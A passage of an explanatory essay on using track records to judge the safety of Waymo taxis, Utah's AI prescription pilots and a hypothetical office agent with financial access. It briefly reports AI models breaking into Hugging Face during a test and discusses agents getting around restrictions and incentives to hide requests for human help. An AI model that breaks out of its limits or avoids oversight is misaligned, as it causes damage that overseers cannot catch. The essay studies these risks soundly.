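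The record is also too short to compare deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Waymo also has evidence from simulations, in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

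### A record made of many software releases

More than half of Waymo's miles are recent. Its taxis had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and they drove about 144 million more in the next nine months. But the total combines many software releases, and Waymo explains that dividing it up would weaken the statistics.

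Suppose Waymo installs a new release on every car and ignores what it knows about earlier ones. By the rule of three, the fleet must drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that the release is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so this would take less than a month. Earlier releases had about one such crash in 90 million miles. Showing that the new release is at least that good would take about 271 million miles without one, or well over a year of driving.

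Waymo can therefore use the miles to detect a disastrous update quickly, but not to rule out one that is several times worse than the version it replaced but still better than a human driver. To rule that out, Waymo has to rely on its assessment before release, in which it tests each candidate against set criteria and writes a safety case. It uses the later crash data to check whether this process works.

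### When many cars stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service.

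In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for help ten times a day, and each request takes a staff member one minute. That is about seven requests a minute, so a dozen staff can usually cope. In a power cut, each car might ask every five minutes. The staff would get 200 requests a minute, and most of the cars would be stuck. Millions of ordinary miles would not have revealed this problem, because few cars need help at the same time on an ordinary day.

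Such a day would hardly show up in the crash comparison either. The comparison includes any collision with a stopped taxi, but a taxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it counts as a success. To know whether the fleet is safe in an emergency, a city needs a separate record of blocked streets and slow responses. It could also ask Waymo to simulate a power cut that affects every car at once.

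### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah. Adults upload five photographs of their face to the company's app and answer questions, and an AI decides whether to prescribe an acne treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

1. **The first 100 patients.** Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
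2. **Up to 500 patients.** The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. **Later patients.** A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or one that the AI has referred to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before late December.

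If physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If they find nothing wrong with the first 500, it is about 0.6%. But Nolla can advance even if physicians object to five of the first 100, because that still meets the company's 95% target. The upper bound would then be about 10%.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set stricter targets for Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions: over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in another renewal pilot, run by Doctronic, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months. That rate would have been too low to advance under Nolla's target.

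The state also changed how it counts Doctronic's cases. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of one common drug could have helped end prior review of the AI's prescriptions for drugs it had hardly handled.

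### What 500 clean cases would leave open

A serious reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients. If Nolla later treated 200,000 people, about 20 would have that reaction. A pilot of this size would probably miss such a risk, so the case for accepting the risk depends on what the AI can prescribe.

Nolla's AI can prescribe only first-line treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as azelaic acid. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug. Fixed rules stop it from treating minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. These limits keep most possible mistakes small, and doctors know the drugs well from decades of use, so the record only has to show that the AI chooses sensibly among fairly safe treatments.

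High agreement with physicians is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the physicians see only the same photographs and answers as the AI, they will miss whatever those leave out. A patient who conceals a pregnancy, for example, could get a prescription that both the AI and the physicians consider safe. To catch such errors, someone has to ask patients later how they are.

In the third stage, physicians will see fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are unsafe. Physicians who review a 10% sample have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Patients who react badly will probably complain, but those who receive a useless cream may stop using it without complaining. In Utah, a severe adverse event does stop the AI from prescribing on its own, and physicians then go back to approving every case.

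If Nolla replaces the model after the 500th patient, the record covers only the old model. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the services in a written proposal, and all parties have to sign any amendment to it. These terms keep the record relevant only if the proposal specifies the model. With patients' consent, Nolla could recover much of the lost evidence by running the new model on the 500 stored cases and having physicians examine every decision that changed. Nolla would still need to test it on some new patients, because the developers may have tuned the new model on the stored cases.

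### Where the reasoning stops

The imagined office agent has a longer record than Nolla's AI will have, with ten million sessions and no known incident. By the rule of three, its incident rate is at most 3 in 10 million sessions. But because it has access to the company's software and bank account, one incident could conceivably cause $1 billion of damage, so its expected loss could be as high as $300 a session.

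If each session saves the company $20 of work, the record alone can't show that the agent is worth using. Showing this would take 150 million clean sessions, or 15 years at the present rate, and the supplier will have replaced the model many times by then. The company also doesn't know how many of its ten million sessions, if any, gave the agent a chance to do $1 billion of damage.

The managers would find it hard to get the kinds of evidence that support the other two records. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, but the managers have no equivalent of police reports from which to learn how often a trusted employee ruins an employer. Utah can limit an acne app to a few drugs, but the office agent is useful because staff can ask it for almost anything. Copying a file is also easier to hide than a crash, because the file looks the same afterward.

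The managers can still trust the agent with part of its work. They could let it search documents it can't change, draft emails that a person sends, and pay suppliers they have already approved, up to a fixed limit. The agent can build up a separate record on each of these jobs, and the restrictions limit the damage a failure could do. For the remaining access, the managers need a different kind of evidence, such as a test of whether the agent could get around its restrictions.

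### Learning from use or proving safety first

People disagree about how much AI companies should rely on experience. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that gradually releasing more capable systems gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from real use. It added that developers who keep a system private until it is very powerful might have only one chance to get it right.

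There is good evidence that laboratory tests miss important failures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted.

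Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, because regulation and caution limit each step. With driverless cars, for example, better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and in turn better technology. This took more than two decades because developers could safely expand those conditions only a little each round. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to be resilient enough to recover and adapt when something goes wrong. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, for instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers.

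Safety engineers start from the worst credible outcome. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describes this practice in oil and gas. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote the essay for MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction from AI. Well-run plants routinely accept no more than very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death from a single source. A company does not begin an operation that could kill many people unless someone can show that it is safe enough.

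The essay also notes that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, resolved to leave if the probability was above 3 in a million. The physicists could calculate this probability from known physics before the first test. A track record would have been useless because the first failure would have destroyed everything.

All three positions accept that people learn from failures they survive. OpenAI wants to avoid having only one chance, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on recovery, and the engineer notes that operators can usually fix a visible failure unless it is catastrophic. Suppose it takes ten serious failures to learn how to make a technology safe. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unrecoverable, the overall chance of disaster is about 0.01%, and learning from use is sensible. The overall chance rises to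 almost 10% if the risk per failure is 1%. Much of the disagreement is about which risk per failure is closer to the truth for advanced AI.

Both sides face a serious difficulty. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so holding back a release does not prevent every serious failure. Agents can also spread faster than driverless cars, because a user can remove a safeguard by changing one setting. But the engineer admits that the usual methods of risk assessment mostly fail for AI smarter than people, so demanding proof of safety first would mean not building such AI for now, as the essay recommends.

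A person can support Utah's pilot and still object to giving the office agent full access, because a bad acne prescription would almost never kill the patient or end the program. Even so, the Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead with the Doctronic agreement without consulting it, and asked that people with medical backgrounds review every proposal before it starts. The state now sends proposals to independent clinicians first, and demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

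### Keeping a record valid

The retailer's managers could avoid many of these problems if they wrote down more than the number of incidents. An invented record for the agent's first year might look like this.

| Entry | First year |
|---|---|
| System | January's model, with the same instructions and refund tool all year |
| Use | Refunds of up to $100, with no access to the customer database |
| Exposure | 400,000 conversations, including 60 requests to pay into a different bank account |
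| Incidents | None known |
| Near misses | Nine wrong refunds that staff stopped in time |
| Search | Staff found 54 of 60 errors planted in the logs |
| Stress tests | A simulated product recall and 2,000 simulated frauds |
| Changes that reset the record | A new model, a new tool, a higher refund limit or less human review |

The record should list the version and the use together, so that a manager who wants to raise the refund limit can see that the record does not cover a higher one. If the managers remove the staff who stopped the nine wrong refunds, they should expect about nine incidents in a similar year, plus any that the staff never saw.

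Rewards can distort these entries. If the retailer judges its supplier by how rarely the agent asks for human help, the supplier has a reason to make it ask less often, even when it needs help. Utah's agreements treat handing a case to a human as correct behaviour, so a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. The retailer could likewise treat reporting a near miss as correct behaviour and thank employees who do it.

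Because staff found 90% of the planted errors, the upper bound on the failure rate rises slightly, from 7.5 to about 8.3 per million conversations. It helps if someone other than the supplier searches for errors. In Utah, outside auditors examine decisions with patients' identities removed, and Waymo's published data let anyone check its totals.

Stress tests should not depend on what happened recently. As with stressed VaR, the managers can keep the worst week they know of as a permanent test, and they should add disasters that happened to other companies. A simulated recall has to send thousands of customers to the agent and the human staff at the same time, or it will miss the kind of failure that stopped the taxis in San Francisco.

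The managers should agree on which changes reset the record before they want to make one. Someone who has already promised a new feature will find it easy to argue that the change is too small to matter. But discarding the whole record after every update could also do harm, because the retailer might postpone a security fix to protect its record. A better rule depends on the type of change. The managers could keep the record and rerun the tests after correcting the wording of a reply, but start a new count after changing the model. They could also give the new model 1% of conversations at first and have the supervisor read every refund above $50 again.
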